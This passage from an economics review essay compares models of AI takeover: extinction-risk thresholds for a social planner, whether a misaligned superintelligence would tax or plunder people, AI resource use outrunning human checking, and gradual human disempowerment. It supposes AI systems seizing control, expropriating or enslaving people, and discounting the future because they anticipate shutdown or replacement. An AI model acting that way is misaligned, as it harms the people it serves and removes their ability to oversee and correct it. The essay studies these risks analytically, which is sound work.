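where C is consumption as a multiple of what people need to survive. Death has a utility of zero. They compare a safe future that grows at 1.75% a year with a takeover that brings faster growth and a risk of extinction. The table gives the largest one-off risk (p*) that the planner accepts if people either die at once or live in abundance for ever. The last column covers a takeover that is certain to end in extinction, and gives the shortest delay the planner would accept at ρ = 3% and 30% growth.

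| γ | ρ = 1%, 30% growth | ρ = 3%, 30% growth | ρ = 5%, 30% growth | ρ = 3%, 10% growth | Shortest delay before certain extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 45% | 34% | 20% | 42 years |
| 1.5 | 0.22% | 0.28% | 0.28% | 0.18% | 196 years |
| 2 | 0.0007% | 0.0012% | 0.0013% | 0.0009% | 379 years |

With γ at 0.7, a ρ of 3% and 30% growth, the value of a good takeover is infinite, so the planner accepts any risk short of certainty. Growiec and Prettner prefer γ = 1.5, at which the planner accepts a risk of at most 0.28%. They write that a more patient planner accepts a higher immediate risk, which is true of their results for γ = 1. At γ = 1.5, however, making the planner more patient by lowering ρ from 3% to 0.2% reduces the accepted risk from 0.28% to 0.08%.

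With γ = 1.5, the 0.28% and the 196 years are equivalent. At a ρ of 3%, everything after year 196 makes up about 0.28% of the future's value, so losing it for certain is as bad as a 0.28% chance of losing everything now. The planner therefore accepts more risk when the catastrophe is delayed. If an AI with bad goals would kill everyone 50 years after the takeover, the planner accepts a 1.2% chance of this, on top of a 0.003% chance of immediate extinction, because only 22% of the future's value lies beyond year 50. With γ = 2, the planner rejects the takeover because even the 0.003% chance of immediate extinction is too high.

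Growiec and Prettner try two formulas for a hazard that builds up as the economy grows. In one, the hazard rises with consumption towards a ceiling, and the planner accepts a ceiling of at most 0.009% a year when γ is 1.5. Humanity would survive about 11,000 years on average under a constant hazard at that level. The hazard hardly builds up in this version, because with their numbers it starts at 90% of its ceiling and gets very close to it within about three years.

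In the other formula, the hazard rises with the logarithm of consumption and has no ceiling. The paper reports that a planner with γ = 1.5 would never accept such a hazard, but this result appears to reflect the limits of the computation. Under the paper's own formulas, the planner would accept a hazard that started at about 0.004% a year and rose by about 0.0001 percentage points each year.

### The value of life behind these numbers

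These limits are far stricter than those in Jones's model of a one-off risk, mostly because being alive has such a high value in Growiec and Prettner's function. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times what they need to survive. A year of life is then worth 11 times a year's consumption when γ = 1, 430 times when γ = 1.5 and 47,000 times when γ = 2. For an American who consumes $40,000 a year, the last figure is nearly $2 billion per year of life.

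Putting Jones's value of six years' consumption into Growiec and Prettner's comparison, with ρ at 3% and growth of 30%, changes the answers a great deal:

| γ | Accepted risk in their calibration | Accepted risk if a year of life is worth six years' consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.0012% | 8% |

A planner with γ = 1.5 would now accept certain extinction after 63 years rather than 196. A risk of 16% is close to the mean estimate in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, so for γ = 1.5 the advice to avoid transformative AI unless it is almost completely safe depends on the value of life. One can argue for a higher value than Jones's, which covers only what people would pay to protect themselves. But nobody has shown that the right multiple is 430 or 47,000, and in this model the multiple results from the choice of units for consumption.

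The result also depends on the premise that fast growth requires a takeover. If AI under human control could raise growth to 10% a year, a takeover would bring a smaller benefit. With γ = 1.5 and the original value of life, the accepted risk would then fall from 0.28% to about 0.1%.

### How much would people pay for safety?

Growiec and Prettner report willingness to pay only for γ = 1. With higher values the planner either rejects the takeover or would give up almost everything for safety. At 30% growth and a ρ of 3%, people in a safe, AI-run economy would give up these shares of their consumption every year, for ever, rather than face the danger:

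- 87.5% to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction
- 92% to avoid certain extinction after 100 years
- 94% to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction followed by a 10% chance of extinction after 50 years
- 1% to avoid a hazard that rises to one in a million a year.

Slower growth or a higher ρ lowers these amounts. At 5% growth and a ρ of 5%, avoiding the 10% chance of immediate extinction is worth 69% of consumption.

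People paying 87.5% of their consumption each year would start with an eighth of what they consume now, so the first few years would be very hard. But consumption in this future grows so fast that they would be back at today's level after seven years. Most of that growth depends on AI, so a government can't treat 87.5% as a guide to how much of today's economy to spend on safety research.

Growiec and Prettner also find that people would give up almost all their consumption to avoid a hazard that rises with the logarithm of consumption. They describe such risks as already close to zero, but with their numbers the hazard would start at about 0.9% a year, nine times the rate in the Stern Review.

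Their claim that people should give up at least 10% of consumption even on Yann LeCun's very low estimate of the risk needs a larger correction. The calculation uses a 1% chance of bad initial goals and a 1% chance of later failure, but both apply only after a takeover, which has a probability of 0.5% in their own illustration of LeCun's view. Including that probability reduces the willingness to pay from about 25% of consumption to about 0.14%, at 30% growth and a ρ of 3%. Even 0.14% would be well above current spending on AI safety.

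### When would a misaligned AI keep people alive?

Growiec and Prettner assume that an AI with the wrong goals leads to extinction. Thompson (2026) questions this assumption in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, first released in November 2025. Thompson grants that an AI far more capable than people might care nothing for them and want their resources, but asks whether it would gain more by taking everything or by leaving people able to produce.

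In Thompson's example, the AI wants zinc that people own. If governments can still punish theft with smaller losses than the theft would cause, the AI does better to buy the zinc. If no government is strong enough, people may be able to move some of their production to the territory of a rival AI that takes less. The local AI then has a reason to limit what it takes so that it doesn't lose its suppliers.

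If one AI controls everything and people can't leave, it can still profit by taxing them instead of robbing them. Suppose it could seize goods worth 100 this year, after which people would produce only 10 a year for it to take. Alternatively, it could take 60 every year and leave people enough to keep working. Thompson's condition for choosing the tax is

d(S − s) ≥ S − T,

where S is the amount it can seize now, s is what it can take in each later year, T is the yearly tax, and d is the weight it puts on next year's goods compared with this year's. With these numbers d has to be at least 0.44, so even a rather impatient AI would choose the tax.

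Thompson's hardest case is an AI with only one opportunity to take anything. People can respond by producing just enough to live on, which leaves little worth stealing. To get more, the AI has to pay people for goods they haven't made yet. This works if the AI values those goods enough to wait for them, and if people deliver them as agreed.

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if punishment, escape and patience all fail at once. He expects a digital AI to be patient because it has no natural lifespan. But an AI that expected people to shut it down, or a newer system to replace it, would discount the future for the same reason as people who may die early. Thompson also warns that training AI systems to care only about the short term, which some researchers propose as a safety measure, could make a powerful system more likely to plunder.

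The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that human output is worth having. Thompson defends this assumption with comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. An AI might leave the zinc to people because its own computing power was more valuable for other work. But people also need land, energy and food, and the AI might produce more by using those resources to run machines.

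If so, patience no longer protects people. Suppose an AI could earn 60 a year by taxing people, or it could clear them off their land, which would leave it with no income for one year but 70 every year after that. It would keep taxing them if it valued next year's goods at less than 86% of this year's, and get rid of them if it were more patient.

Human labour may lose its value. *The AI Risk Spectrum* cites estimates by Barnett (2025) of a 33% chance that wages fall below subsistence level within 20 years, and a 67% chance within a century. Wages would fall this far if AI workers multiplied faster than the factories and other equipment they need, so that each extra worker added less to output. The production function in *The Economics of p(doom)* has a similar implication, because the human share of total thinking shrinks towards zero.

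Thompson also considers a self-sufficient AI that doesn't want anything from people but harms them by accident, for example through pollution. He suggests that people could pay it to stop, but it is hard to see what they could offer such an AI.

Even if the argument is right, it gives more reason to expect that people would survive than that they would live well. Thompson accepts that the AI could enslave people and would give them food, medical care and schooling only to the extent that this made them more productive.

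### Do resources used by AI count as welfare?

A takeover that starves people while machines prosper is a total loss if only people matter. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, leave that judgement open by adding a second term to the welfare function:

W = ∫ e^(−rt) [U(C) + λV(X)] dt.

C is human consumption, r is the discount rate, and X is the resources that AI systems use for purposes people didn't intend. V converts those resources into welfare, and λ is the weight given to that welfare. AI is a parasite if λ is 0, so everything it uses for itself is a loss, and humanity's successor if λ is 1, so its consumption counts in full. Suppose a takeover reduces human welfare from 100 to zero and gives AI systems a welfare of 400. The planner should then oppose the takeover if λ is below a quarter and welcome it if λ is higher.

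The amount of resources lost to AI depends on how well people can check its work:

X = (1 − τ)(1 − s)L.

L is the amount of work AI systems do, s is the share that people can check at a reasonable cost, and τ measures how closely the systems' goals match human intentions. If L is 100, s is 60% and τ is 0.75, the loss is 10. If AI work grows tenfold, the share people can check falls to 20% and τ stays the same, the loss rises to 200. Catalini and colleagues expect checking to fall behind AI work because it takes scarce human time, while computing power keeps making AI cheaper. Automation also removes the junior jobs in which people learn to judge such work.

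Growiec and Prettner see slow human decisions as a bottleneck that prevents explosive growth. Catalini and colleagues warn against bypassing the same bottleneck, because growth that outruns human checking can produce a "Hollow Economy", in which measured output soars while the resources left for people shrink. If Catalini and colleagues are right, some of the growth that seems to require a takeover wouldn't be worth having.

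The successor view doesn't fit the definition of X very well. Examples of X include software with hidden security flaws and an investment fund that looks profitable until it collapses. These may benefit no one, human or machine, so setting λ to 1 could count pure waste as welfare. A planner would first have to separate resources that improve the lives of AI systems, if such systems can have good lives, from resources that benefit no one. Economists have no data on V or λ.

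### Losing control without dying out

People could also lose control without a sudden takeover. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people's work. Wages make up about 60% of US GDP, and consumer spending about 70%. If AI did the work, most income would no longer go to workers, and firms would have less reason to make what workers want. Governments that taxed AI profits instead of wages would depend less on their citizens.

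*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI will keep advancing without interruption while people lose power. A financial crash or a popular revolt could interrupt this process, but that would help only if it happened while people could still regain control.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay well off but control a shrinking share of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Growiec and colleagues describe how the first might lead to the second. At first, AI systems respect human property, and both sides accumulate machines. Suppose people start with 99% of the capital, and their holdings grow by 2% a year while the AI systems' holdings grow by 30%. After 20 years people own 44% of the total, and after 40 years less than 1%, although their wealth has more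 than doubled. The AI systems might then compete with people for land and energy, or stop respecting their property.

The usual planner's sum gives these outcomes very different values. The table compares each outcome with a future in which people stay in control and consumption grows by 1.75% a year, using Jones's value of life, with γ at 1.5 and ρ at 3%.

| Human consumption after losing control | Change in the value of the future |
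|---|---|
| Still grows by 1.75% a year | None |
| Stays at today's level for ever | −7% |
| Falls by half for ever | −20% |
| Falls to a tenth for ever | −74% |
| Falls to a sixteenth for ever | −100%, the same as extinction |

The first row shows a serious gap in this approach. People could lose all say over their future without any loss of welfare in the model, as long as they kept getting richer at the normal rate. At the other extreme, Growiec and Prettner's calculations give permanent disempowerment a utility of zero, the same as extinction.

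*Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) measures human economic power directly, as the share of all labour income that goes to people instead of AI. This share falls to zero when AI does all the work. But it leaves out income from property, so people who owned all the robots would then have no power by this measure, even if they could switch them off. The share of capital that people own is a better measure when machines do most of the work, though legal ownership gives people little power if an AI can ignore it.

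A modeller could instead subtract a fixed amount from each year's utility for the loss of control itself. No market puts a price on this loss, but break-even analysis can show how large it would have to be for a planner to refuse the takeover. Under the assumptions in the table, a takeover by a well-behaved AI that raised growth to 30% a year would increase the value of the future by 19%. The planner should still refuse it if living without control reduced each year's welfare by more than a fifth of the value of a year of life today.

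An AI whose goal was to help people would also have to choose whose welfare to promote, and people would have no way to correct its choice. Growiec and Prettner point out that an AI maximising total welfare might create an enormous population whose lives were barely worth living. One that maximised average welfare might keep the population small by limiting births or even killing people.
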